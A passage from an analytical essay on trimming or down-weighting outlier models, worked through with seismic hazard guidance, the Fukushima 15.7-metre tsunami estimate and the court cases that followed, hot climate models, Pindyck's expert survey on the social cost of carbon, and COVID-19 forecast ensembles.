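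The National Academies reviewed the guidance and liked the idea of a facilitator who leads structured discussions among the experts. In the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, the reviewers were less sure that experts could judge what the whole informed community thinks. If they can't, nobody knows whether the lone expert represents one specialist in a hundred or one in ten. The reviewers suggested that combining opinions by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula.

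### Extreme branches in current practice

Analysts now usually arrange alternative models in a logic tree, where each model is a branch with a weight. They calculate the hazard for each combination of branches and average the results using the weights. An extreme model can therefore stay in the study with a low weight and affect the mean in proportion to that weight, but only if the evaluators included it in the first place.

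DOE cancelled its 1992 standard in 2001. DOE's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (2002) requires designers to use the mean hazard curve, so an extreme branch can once again influence a design directly. Unlike in LLNL's original study, analysts who follow the SSHAC guidance are supposed to give reasons for the branch's weight.

It is hard to tell how much the guidance has changed the results. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) covers thirty studies, about half of which followed the guidance. The level of effort, which under the guidance ranges from a small team to several interacting panels, had a limited effect on how much uncertainty a study reported. Studies that followed the guidance varied less from one another. This consistency might come from better procedures, but it could also mean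 that analysts have learned what range their colleagues expect.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas offer their figures as a benchmark for new studies but warn that analysts might anchor on them. An unusually wide range is a good reason to check a study's inputs. Narrowing the range merely to match other studies would be trimming, even if every model stayed in the logic tree.

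## The 15.7-metre tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Earthquakes have not yet settled the dispute over ground motion in the eastern United States, but a disputed tsunami estimate for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was tested within three years. In 2008 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), received a calculation that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, and asked for more research. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant to about that height, and three reactors melted down.

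The 15.7-metre estimate is a weaker example for critics of dropping outlier models than it first appears, because many seismologists accepted the assumption behind it and the earthquake that came was not the one the model described.

### Two documents from 2002

The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and the seawater pumps stood on ground at 4 metres. The original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height that waves from an earthquake in Chile had reached on the Fukushima coast.

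The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022) describes a standard method for setting such heights, which the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002. Analysts choose the past tsunami that affected the site most and fit a model of the fault to the heights it reached along the coast. They then vary the fault's properties within reasonable limits, simulate each version and design for the highest wave. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, this gave 5.4 to 5.7 metres, so the company raised pumps and made buildings watertight. The method included no earthquake along the deep trench off Fukushima, because nobody had a record of one there.

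In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment that contradicted this. It treated the whole strip beside the Japan Trench, from Sanriku in the north to Boso near Tokyo, as a single zone. It concluded that an earthquake like the one that devastated Sanriku in 1896 could happen anywhere in that zone, and estimated the probability of one within 30 years at about 20 percent. The expected size was 8.2 in tsunami magnitude, which measures an earthquake by the waves it produces.

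The probability came from only three earthquakes, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. That is about one every 130 years, and if they occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

$$1-e^{-30/130} \approx 0.21.$$

This figure covers the whole strip, so the chance off Fukushima alone was lower. The count of three was also open to dispute, because one of the experts involved had argued in print that an undersea landslide caused the 1611 tsunami.

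According to a Tokyo High Court judgment, the Cabinet Office's disaster-prevention staff thought the evidence for the forecast was too thin to justify heavy spending. They would have preferred not to have it published, but settled for a warning in the preface about the limits of the data. In March 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its forecasts from A to D. It gave this one an A for the size of the earthquake but a C, meaning "somewhat low", for both its location and its probability.

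Seismologists were more favourable to the assumption behind the later estimate, that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. When the civil engineers' society surveyed them in 2004, they gave this view an average weight of 0.6, and gave 0.4 to the view that it couldn't happen off Fukushima.

### An earthquake moved south

In 2006 regulators told nuclear plant owners to recheck their plants against tsunamis that were extremely rare but still reasonable to expect. TEPCO's civil engineers decided they couldn't ignore the long-term assessment, partly because experts who would review the recheck supported it. To calculate the tsunami's height, an affiliated company took the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and varied its properties as the civil engineers' method required.

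The highest simulated wave reached 15.707 metres, at the southeast edge of the site. On the east side, directly in front of Units 1 to 4, the water reached only 9.3 metres, below the ground the buildings stood on. The sea would therefore enter at the southeast corner and spread north, with a depth of about 2.6 metres beside Unit 4.

The estimate was given to three decimal places, but the model wasn't that precise. The engineer who presented the result in June 2008 said there was no seismological basis for using the 1896 fault off Fukushima, but also that it couldn't be ruled out scientifically. The figure was a worst case with no probability attached. An earlier study for TEPCO, finished in December 2004, had given equal weight to the two views about the trench and put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at Unit 4 at slightly below 1 in 100,000 a year.

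That is more than 700 times lower than the assessment's rate of one earthquake every 130 years. Halving the rate to account for the disagreement, and reducing it again because only part of the strip lies off Fukushima, might explain a factor of ten. The rest presumably comes from simulations in which the earthquake happened but the wave at Unit 4 stayed below 10 metres. Someone could therefore accept the assessment and still think the main site was very unlikely to flood.

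### TEPCO's decision to wait

At the June meeting, the engineers told Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, that a wall would have to be about 10 metres high, on ground 10 metres above sea level, because the wave would rise to about 20 metres when it hit the wall. On 31 July, Muto decided to have the civil engineers' society study the assessment and to keep the existing design height until the study was finished.

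TEPCO defended this decision after the accident. Its *The scale of the tsunami far exceeded all previously held expectations and knowledge* (2012) points out that no large earthquake had ever occurred along the trench off Fukushima, that the fault model was in doubt, and that neither the national disaster council nor local governments had planned for such an event. It also cites a 2006 analysis which estimated that a tsunami above 10 metres would occur once every 100,000 to a million years, though TEPCO says it never took this figure literally. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the 2008 trial had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

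The best rebuttals to TEPCO come from its own staff. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* collects testimony from the later trials. Toshimichi Kaneto, an engineer, said he knew of no technical material that could overturn the assessment, and he expected the society's study to confirm that a large tsunami was possible. His group manager saw the referral as "buying time". Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager who had opposed countermeasures, told prosecutors that the 15.7-metre figure made him uncomfortable and that preparing for it seemed unrealistic, but he admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds.

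Most of TEPCO's stated reasons concern the evidence for the model, which is what someone screening models would consider. But the main reason, that none of the three known earthquakes struck off Fukushima, is weak. If each had a one in four chance of striking there, the chance that all three would miss would be about 42 percent, so the gap in the record is poor evidence that the area was safe. Yamashita came much closer to trimming, because he objected to the size of the prediction and the cost of acting on it.

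The unanimity rule would not have helped if the status quo was a running plant with no new wall. The civil engineers' model included no earthquake off Fukushima, so under that model the wall would have cost money and brought no benefit, and this alone could have been enough to block it. The rule would have protected people only if the default had been to keep the reactors off until every plausible model showed that running them was worthwhile.

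The decision to wait also delayed other work. In 2009 the civil engineers proposed a joint team from several departments, which would have included people who understood the reactors. Their manager consulted a colleague in charge of equipment, who asked how they could expect busy manufacturers to work on the problem before the water level was settled. The civil engineers' society was still considering the level, so the proposal did not go ahead.

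### The Jogan tsunami

A second line of research concerned the Jogan tsunami of 869. The geologist Kenji Satake and colleagues had reconstructed its source from sand it left on plains north of Fukushima. TEPCO received a draft of their paper in 2008, ran the model for its own plant and got a tsunami height of 9.2 metres. A wave that high would have swamped the pumps but stayed below the main buildings.

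Satake's paper called for more surveys, so TEPCO did its own search for tsunami sand. It found deposits at a height of about 4 metres in the north of Fukushima Prefecture and none in the south, and concluded that these findings didn't fit the 9.2-metre result. Missing sand is limited evidence, because layers can erode over eleven centuries. Still, taken at face value, neither the sand nor the model indicated that water would reach the 10-metre ground. According to the Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024), the Tokyo High Court later held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami above that level from an earthquake the size of Jogan.

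Some experts still thought the response was far too slow. Kageyama (2012), in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*, reports that in June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami specialist at a government institute, demanded to know why a regulatory panel had not dealt with Jogan at all. On 3 March 2011 TEPCO staff asked government officials to reword a draft that could be read as saying such earthquakes had happened repeatedly, and a revised draft five days later added that there were not enough data to tell. On 7 March TEPCO briefed the nuclear regulator on the higher estimates and promised a new assessment of the plant by October.

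### The earthquake that came

Four days after that briefing, several sections of the fault ruptured together. TEPCO maintains that neither it nor the government's earthquake bodies had considered an earthquake this large.

| | 2008 calculation | 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Area of the source | 200 by 50 km | 450 by 200 km |
| Highest water level at the plant | 15.7 m | about 15.5 m |
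| Greatest depth near the main buildings | 2.6 m | 5.5 m |
| Where the sea reached Units 1 to 4 | southeast | southeast and east |

The 15.5 metres is the 5.5-metre depth added to the height of the ground. It is very close to the calculated maximum of 15.7 metres, but most of the other figures differ widely. One Supreme Court justice, Hiroyuki Kanno, noted that the actual earthquake released more than 20 times the energy of the one in the assessment. The calculation reached its maximum at one corner, from a smaller earthquake nearby, so the close match in height is partly a coincidence.

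A model can be wrong about how a disaster will happen and still lead to a useful precaution, as when false disaster models keep Cohen and Hutter's agent away from new events. But a seawall is a much narrower precaution than avoiding new events, and one built for the wave in the model may fail against a different wave.

### What the courts decided

This was the main issue when evacuees sued the State for failing to make TEPCO act. The Sendai High Court found for them in 2020, but the Supreme Court of Japan reversed that ruling on 17 June 2022. The majority called the 2008 calculation a reasonable estimate with a safety margin. They reasoned that a wall designed from that estimate would have mainly blocked water from the southeast, and would probably have let in a large amount from the east. They therefore concluded that the State's failure to order the wall hadn't caused the accident. Justice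 Mamoru Miura dissented.

Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the majority, considered what would have happened if the assessment had been exactly right. The 1896 earthquake shook the land only moderately, so he thought the plant would probably have kept its outside electricity and could have kept the running reactors cool. If he is right, even the tsunami in the warning might not have caused a meltdown.

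Courts have since followed the 2022 ruling. According to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits on 22 January 2026, which left TEPCO liable for damages and the State not liable. In *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 张 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency that the Osaka District Court reached the same result on 2 September 2026 and that the plaintiffs said they would appeal.

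The executives' criminal case ended in acquittal on 5 March 2025, when the Supreme Court of Japan, in *業務上過失致死傷被告事件*, upheld a ruling that the long-term assessment carried weight but didn't show a realistic possibility of a tsunami above the plant's 10-metre ground level. The judges cited the assessment's lack of positive support, its low reliability grade and the reluctance of public bodies to adopt it in full. The prosecuting lawyers hadn't argued that TEPCO could have finished a wall in time, so the question was whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down. The lower court had held that such a drastic step required a correspondingly high degree of foreseeability.

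In the shareholders' suit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, the largest part of it for compensation to victims. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025, ruling that the executives couldn't reasonably have predicted the tsunami.

Judges called the same estimate reasonable in 2022, when they were considering a wall, and too weak in the 2025 criminal case, when they were considering a shutdown of a plant that helped to supply Tokyo. These judgments can be consistent, because a more expensive precaution needs a higher probability of disaster to justify it, as in the ten-model example. The rulings don't show that TEPCO was right to wait. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but an operator deciding whether to protect a reactor should act on much weaker evidence. 前田 (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, regards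 the acquittal as the expected result under existing negligence law.

### Hindsight and forgotten warnings

People remember the 15.7-metre estimate because a tsunami of that height came so soon after it. In July 2008, someone who fully accepted the assessment would have put the chance of such an earthquake anywhere along the strip by March 2011 at about 2 percent. The same delay would usually have done no harm, and hardly anyone would now know about it. The outcome therefore makes the warning look much stronger than it was. That doesn't excuse the delay, because a 2 percent chance can be far too high when the loss is a meltdown.

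To learn how often such warnings come true, we would also need to count the ones that didn't. Companies rarely publish their internal calculations, and courts don't examine the files of plants that never flooded. Even at Fukushima, the engineers' rejected proposals became public only through trials between 2017 and 2019. The Headquarters' reliability grades supply a small part of the count, since it graded 18 possible earthquakes and gave five of them a C for location, as it did this one. But these were forecasts of earthquakes, not of disasters at particular plants, and an earthquake given a 20 percent chance should fail to occur four times in five even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

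It is unclear whether this forecast succeeded. The predicted magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima didn't happen, so the forecast succeeded only if any giant tsunami from the trench counts. The case therefore gives very little support to the claim that minority warnings are usually accurate. It supports the weaker claim that dropping a disputed model can remove the only sign of danger from a decision, although this model predicted a different earthquake from the one that happened.

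### Precautions that didn't need the full model

TEPCO had options between building a huge seawall and doing nothing. Slides for a February 2008 meeting of its top managers listed spare motors for the seawater pumps, waterproof motors, a building around the pumps, and better seals on doors and pipe openings. The planners were considering a wave of at least 7.7 metres, which would have reached only the pumps. These steps might not have prevented the 2011 accident, when water also destroyed electrical equipment inside the main buildings. According to EurAsian Times' *Worst Nuclear Disaster Since Chernobyl*, the shareholders argued for measures better suited to flooding inside the buildings, such as emergency power on higher ground.

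Justice Kanno rejected this argument in 2022. He found no sign that any expert had seriously proposed such measures in addition to a seawall before the accident, or that specialists then regarded watertight buildings as a reliable defence. He is right that these measures seem more obvious now, but TEPCO had already made some buildings more watertight after 2002, so the idea was at least familiar.

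Whether equipment survived in 2011 seems to have depended a lot on where it was. Unit 3's battery-powered supply was on a mezzanine above the basement floor, so it escaped the flood and kept a cooling system working for around 35 hours. Four of Unit 2's low-voltage panels, in a different area from the rest, also still worked.

Such measures can be worthwhile even for someone who doubts the model. As a rough calculation, suppose one of them halves the chance of a meltdown when a tsunami covers the 10-metre ground, and the loss from a meltdown is the District Court's 13.3 trillion yen. If such a tsunami has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, the measure saves an average of about 67 million yen a year. At 1 in 1,000, it saves about 6.7 billion. The lower amount might pay for some batteries on a hill, though probably not for a 10-metre wall. Neither amount includes the harm that money can't repair.

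The easiest step was to tell the regulator. TEPCO didn't have to believe the 15.7-metre estimate to report it, and reporting it would have let someone else decide how seriously to take it. In the 2025 case, Justice Kusano wrote that TEPCO should have reported the result promptly but waited more than two years and ten months. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months. He reasoned that if the State had ordered new defences, each reactor would have stayed off after its next inspection until the work was complete, and all those on the 10-metre ground might have been off when the tsunami came. He acknowledged that the State might not have given the order.

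## Hot climate models and trimmed estimates of climate damage

Climate scientists can partly check their models against observations, which TEPCO couldn't do with its tsunami model before 2011. The planet has been warming for decades, and a model that predicts extreme warming usually implies that it should already have warmed a lot. In 2021, scientists used such evidence to give less weight to the models that predicted the most warming. The economist Robert Pindyck had no comparable evidence when he surveyed experts about the damage from climate change, and he dropped some answers because they were extreme.

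### Why some models run hot

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet warms when the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air doubles. *Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of it. Equilibrium sensitivity is the eventual warming if CO2 doubles and stays doubled. The transient response is the warming by the year CO2 doubles if it rises by 1 percent a year, which takes about 70 years. It is lower than equilibrium sensitivity because the deep ocean warms slowly.

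Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose sixth round is called CMIP6. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), an article by Hausfather's group, reports that 27 percent of the CMIP6 models were more sensitive than any model in the previous round, and that 18 percent had an equilibrium sensitivity above 5°C.

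Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) mentions two proposed causes of the hot models' high sensitivity. Clouds amplify warming more strongly in these models, and the models may represent aerosols (fine particles, most of which cool the planet) differently. Hausfather and colleagues add that the new models treat ice, water and clouds in more detail, and that improving one process can shift a model's sensitivity unpredictably. The hot models therefore came from serious attempts to get the physics right.

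### Testing the models against the past

Recent warming provides one test of the hot models. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) explains that a very sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling can simulate much the same past warming as a less sensitive model with weak cooling. This overlap is less of a problem after about 1990, when aerosol trends were stable or falling. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, described two studies in which many hot models warmed substantially faster over this period than the real planet.

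Researchers have also tested hot models against ancient climates, and according to Carbon Brief, the models they tested struggled to simulate the last ice age. A 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from ancient climates, recent observations and the physics of processes such as cloud formation, and concluded that scientists should narrow the range of climate sensitivity. ISIMIP's *Too Hot To Be True* (2022), slides from a project that compares models of climate impacts, also includes measurements of ocean heat as evidence.

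The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had traditionally weighted every model equally. Its 2021 report put equilibrium sensitivity between 2.5 and 4°C with a probability of 66 percent, and between 2 and 5°C with a probability of 90 percent. To project global temperatures, the IPCC averaged three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched past warming. It then combined this average with a simpler model tuned to its best estimate of sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, this lowered projected temperatures in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C compared with the plain CMIP6 average. It reduced the projected warming after 2015–2020 by 15 to 29 percent.

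The IPCC applied this method to global averages, which don't help someone who studies rainfall in one region. Hausfather and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut: use only the models with a transient response between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the IPCC's 66 percent range. This discards about 40 percent of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's projections.

The shortcut is mainly screening, even though it excludes models based on a prediction, their transient response, because its limits came from outside evidence and not from where most of the models lay. It is still crude, because it doesn't check how well each model fits the past. In Boardman and colleagues' list, one French model and one Norwegian model simulated almost identical warming between 1975 and 2024, 0.84 and 0.83°C. Their transient responses are 2.48 and 1.33°C, so the screen drops the first for being too hot and the second for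 being too cool. Each figure comes from a single run, which chance variations can affect, but past warming clearly doesn't determine sensitivity very precisely.

### Keeping the hot models for risk

In Carbon Brief, Hausfather's group recommended using the hot models to study tail risk rather than discarding them. They put the chance of an equilibrium sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5 percent, but they thought there were too many hot models. If the chance is 5 percent but 18 percent of models are above 5°C, each hot model should get about a quarter of an ordinary model's weight.

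An invented example shows how much the weight matters. Suppose climate sensitivity is either 3 or 5.5°C and damage rises with the cube of warming.

| Weight on 5.5°C | Average damage | Share of damage from the hot case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hot models dropped) | 27 | 0% |
| 5% | 34 | 24% |
| 18% (all models equal) | 52 | 57% |

A researcher who drops the hot models using Hausfather's screen and never returns to them underestimates the average damage by a fifth. Counting all models equally overestimates it by about half.

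Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the proposal in a letter to *Nature* titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Deep South Challenge also defends the hot runs, as a way to explore "what if" climate sensitivity turns out to be very high. That is a good use for them, but a "what if" case has no probability attached, so a planner deciding how much to spend on a flood barrier still needs a separate estimate of how likely that case is.

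Hausfather's group offers another way to use every model, which is to examine the effects of a given level of warming regardless of when each model reaches it. A hot model may reach 2°C too early and still simulate rainfall at 2°C well. For example, projections of drought in the south-western United States vary a lot between models, but the differences have little to do with climate sensitivity.

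### Whether scientists dismissed the hot models too readily

The website Skeptical Science discusses the argument of a critic who suspected confirmation bias in the proposal to screen models by their sensitivity. The limits partly address this concern because they exclude models whose sensitivity is too low as well as those whose sensitivity is too high. However, scientists had paid much more attention to hot models than to cool ones, and some recent evidence counts against the cool ones.

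Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, used satellite measurements of the planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. The total imbalance is a weak indicator of sensitivity, but a more sensitive model warms faster and so radiates more heat, and it also absorbs more sunlight as ice melts and clouds change. Satellites recorded strong trends in both between 2001 and 2023, and models with an equilibrium sensitivity of 2.93°C or less didn't reproduce them. Models above 4°C gave widely scattered results, so the study is much stronger evidence against cool models than for hot ones.

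Surface warming is also an imperfect test. In recent decades the eastern Pacific has cooled where most models expected it to warm, which has held down global temperatures. A hot model could therefore have overshot because it missed this pattern, even if its sensitivity was about right. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of such natural variation. They found that earlier estimates of the transient response from data ending in 2014 were about 0.3°C too low, partly because of this variation and partly because of what has happened since 2014. They used surface temperatures and satellite data together to estimate a transient response of 1.9 to 2.6°C, and concluded that it was becoming harder to exclude the hot models entirely.

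Boardman and colleagues used surface temperatures up to 2024, including two record-breaking years, and reached a very different result. Their best estimate is 1.81°C, with a range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. The table sorts the 31 models they list by three 90 percent ranges for the transient response.

| Source of range | Range | Models too cool | Models inside | Models too hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | 1.2–2.4°C | 0 | 25 | 6 |
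| Boardman and colleagues | 1.28–2.33°C | 0 | 25 | 6 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | 1.9–2.6°C | 14 | 13 | 4 |

If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, almost half the models are too cool, including many that nobody regarded as outliers. Four of the eight models that Hausfather's screen excludes as too hot would also be kept.

The two studies disagree less than their ranges suggest. When Gyuleva and colleagues used only surface temperatures since 1981, their best estimate was also about 1.8°C. The higher range comes from the satellite record and from the faster warming since 2001. There is only one satellite record of this kind, although independent ocean measurements agree with it closely. The study, which has not yet passed peer review, also found that no model matched both the satellite trends and the surface warming since 1981. All the models may therefore share an error, which would make ranking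 them by how well they fit risky.

The evidence seems strong enough to give the hot models less weight but not to exclude those just above 2.2°C. The four hottest are outside all three ranges, so the case for excluding them is stronger. Because the IPCC's reasons were empirical, new measurements can change the answer, and the satellite data may already be changing it.

### Pindyck's cost per tonne

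Governments that tax or regulate carbon need to estimate the damage each tonne of CO2 does, known as the social cost of carbon. When Pindyck (2018) wrote *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, the US government's figure was about $40 a tonne, and it came from models that combine the climate with the economy. Pindyck argued that the damage formulas in these models had little basis and that almost nothing could be learned from the models about catastrophe. He instead asked experts directly and built an estimate from their answers.

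1. Each expert gave the probability that climate change would reduce world GDP in 50 years by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent if governments took no further steps to cut emissions.
2. Pindyck fitted a probability curve to the answers and calculated the average loss twice, once from the whole curve and once without losses of 20 percent or more.
3. The difference is the yearly benefit of ruling out an extreme loss. He projected it into the future, discounting later benefits.
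4. The experts also estimated how far the growth of emissions would have to fall to make such a loss almost impossible. From this he calculated the total emissions to be cut, also discounted.
5. Dividing the benefit by the emissions cut gives a cost per tonne.

In his worked example, an expert gives a 5 percent chance of losing 20 percent of GDP and a 4 percent chance of losing half. The average loss is about 5 percent, or a little over 2 percent without those two cases. Avoiding them is worth $89 trillion and requires cutting emissions by 1.1 trillion tonnes, which works out to $81 per tonne. This is an average over a long programme of cuts, while most studies estimate the damage from one extra tonne.

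Pindyck emailed 6,833 people who had written highly cited climate research, and about 1,000 replied. He first screened out about 400 replies that were incomplete, nonsensical or too ambiguous to use. He then trimmed the sample by removing anyone whose estimate of the most likely GDP loss in 2150, or of the chance of losing at least 5 percent by 2066, fell in the top or bottom 5 percent of answers. That left 534 people. He fitted one curve to all their probabilities and estimated the chance of losing 20 percent of GDP or more at about 26 percent.

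He then tried trimming 10 percent from each end instead of 5, and keeping only people who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5. The ranges in the table reflect three kinds of probability curve.

| Answers removed from each end | All respondents | Confident respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $209–295 | $108–138 |
| 10 percent | $147–243 | $67–86 |

Pindyck's summary gives $200 or more for the full group, and $80 to $100 after trimming outliers and selecting confident experts. In the table, the second figure is slightly lower, at $67 to $86. The $200 figure also comes from trimmed data. He says the results without any trimming were "qualitatively the same" but doesn't print them.

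In the table, heavier trimming alone lowers the estimate by 17 to 30 percent, depending on the curve. Selecting for confidence alone roughly halves it, and doing both lowers it by about 70 percent.

### Why equal trimming lowers the mean

Removing the same number of answers from each end shifts the average when the answers are skewed. Suppose ten experts put the cost of a tonne of emissions at $10, $20, $30, $40, $60, $80, $120, $200, $400 and $1,040.

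| Answers removed | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|
| None | $200 |
| Lowest two | $246 |
| Highest two | $70 |
| Lowest two and highest two | $88 |

Removing the lowest two raises the mean by $46, while removing the highest two lowers it by $130. If $n$ answers have mean $m$, removing one answer $x$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{m-x}{n-1}.$$

If no answer can be below zero, removing a low one raises the mean by at most $m/(n-1)$, where $m$ is the mean of the $n$ answers. That is about $22 here. No such limit applies to removing a high answer, and removing the $1,040 answer lowers the mean by $93. Trimming therefore pulls the mean towards the median of $70, for the same reason that one extreme ground-motion expert could dominate a mean.

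Estimates of climate damage are often skewed like this. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon due to structural model variation* combines later research with experts' views of its shortcomings. Its mean estimate is $283 per tonne, with 90 percent of the distribution between $32 and $874. The upper limit is more than twice as far from the mean as the lower one.

The trimming in Pindyck's survey directly affected what he was trying to measure. His method estimates the value of eliminating extreme losses, and one of his two tests for outliers was how probable a respondent thought a serious loss was. Applying his formula to the averages he published for the full group indicates that most of the drop in his estimate under heavier trimming came from a smaller contribution by extreme losses.

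### Whether confident experts are more accurate

Pindyck explained the lower figure for confident respondents by saying that they usually gave extreme losses a lower probability. His published averages suggest a different explanation. Let $E_0$ be current annual emissions, $R$ the discount rate, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the growth rates of emissions without and with the cuts. The discounted total to be cut is

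$$\Delta E = \frac{(m_0-m_1)E_0}{(R-m_0)(R-m_1)},$$

which grows without limit as $R$ approaches $m_0$. For all respondents, $R$ averaged 2.93 percent and $m_0$ 2.34 percent. For the confident ones the averages were 2.61 and 2.46 percent, so the gap shrank from 0.59 to 0.15 of a percentage point.

With the 33 billion tonnes of annual emissions from his worked example, the total to be cut rises from about 4.9 trillion tonnes to about 21 trillion, but the benefit only about doubles, so the cost per tonne halves. If the confident respondents had shared the full group's averages for these three rates, the formula would have given them roughly $230 to $295, close to the full group's result. The halving therefore seems to have little to do with their views on catastrophe. Trimming the confident group lowered its estimate further, mostly because the gap shrank again, to 0.10.

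Even if confident experts had given much lower probabilities of disaster, that alone would be a poor reason to prefer their answers. The survey asked no questions with known answers, and nobody can score a forecast for 2066 yet. A rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. The confident respondents also didn't obviously agree with one another more. The fitted curves explained about 20 percent of the variation in their answers, compared with about 37 percent for everyone, although this figure differed a lot between other groups too.

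With so little data, confidence could even be a bad sign. Someone who admits to knowing little about the economy 50 years from now has good reason to leave room for very large losses, so selecting for confidence may remove people who are right to be unsure. Pindyck also worried that people with strong views were more likely to reply, and that some of them exaggerated the probabilities to influence the result. A confidence filter wouldn't necessarily remove those people.

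Pindyck has a better argument for trimming. Probabilities can't be negative, so overestimates of small ones tend to be larger than underestimates. If the true chance of a loss is 5 percent, a careless respondent can underestimate it by at most 5 points but could overestimate it by 50. When many of the highest answers are mistakes of this kind, trimming brings the average closer to the truth. But Pindyck also listed errors that make estimates too low, such as forgetting indirect damage from social unrest or lost ecosystems, and he couldn't tell whether the overall bias was upward or downward. He left readers to choose between $80 and $200 depending on whom they consider an expert.

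A high answer from a careless respondent looks the same in the data as one from an expert with a good argument. An interviewer could ask respondents for their reasoning and use it to screen the answers. Pindyck couldn't interview his respondents, partly because he lacked the resources and partly because strict confidentiality rules prevented him from keeping anything that would identify them. He recommended that later researchers interview their experts.

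## Forecast ensembles for epidemics and heat waves

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2066 that Pindyck collected, but epidemic forecasters can score theirs within weeks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers compared several methods of combining many teams' forecasts, including some that ignore outliers. Ignoring outliers usually made the combined forecast more reliable, which is probably the best evidence for trimming. But the combined forecast of cases did worst at the start of new waves, when a warning would have been most useful.

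### From a mean to a median

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a University of Massachusetts laboratory launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. The Hub combined weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government teams into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public statements.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) explains how the Hub combined forecasts. Each team predicted deaths one to four weeks ahead, and from July 2020 also predicted reported cases. Each forecast was a list of quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. For example, a 97.5 percent quantile of 1,100 cases meant that the team saw a 2.5 percent chance of more than 1,100. The Hub combined the teams' forecasts separately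 at each quantile.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble at first took the mean of the teams' forecasts. In July 2020 it switched to the median, because teams occasionally sent wild forecasts after software errors, bad assumptions or glitches in the data. The median is an extreme form of trimming that discards all but the middle one or two values, so one absurd forecast barely moves it.

One such case was in Ohio in February 2021, when the state's data showed a large spike in deaths. Within a week, a correction had moved those deaths to earlier dates. Two teams' forecasts from before the correction differed by several orders of magnitude. The Hub was using the median by then, but Ray and colleagues still calculated the mean for comparison, and it performed badly.

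They scored forecasts with a penalty for each quantile. If a team's quantile at level $\tau$ is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

$$2\tau(y-q) \text{ if } y>q, \qquad 2(1-\tau)(q-y) \text{ if } y\le q.$$

The weighted interval score is the average penalty over all the quantiles of a forecast, and lower scores are better. A 97.5 percent quantile that is 1,000 cases too low gets a penalty of 1,950 points, while one that is 1,000 too high gets a penalty of 50.

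In most of the comparisons, the median's average and worst scores were both better than the mean's, often by a large margin. The two did about equally well in most weeks, so the gap came mainly from the mean's occasional serious failures. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports that a similar hub in Europe also switched from the mean to the median in July 2021. There the mean's average score for deaths was about 666 points worse than the median's.

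*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of US deaths over 79 weeks. The Hub's ensemble had the best score, with 39 percent less error than a baseline that predicted no change. Its 95 percent intervals contained 90 percent of the outcomes. It ranked in the top half of the models more than three-quarters of the time, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model.

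However, the switch to the median made forecasts of cases less well calibrated. The median's quantiles were generally lower than the mean's, and the ensembles' case forecasts already tended to be too low, so outcomes fell below the median's quantiles less often than they should have. Trimming protected the Hub from absurdly high forecasts partly by lowering its quantiles, which also made its forecasts less likely to cover real increases.

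### Who foresaw the surges

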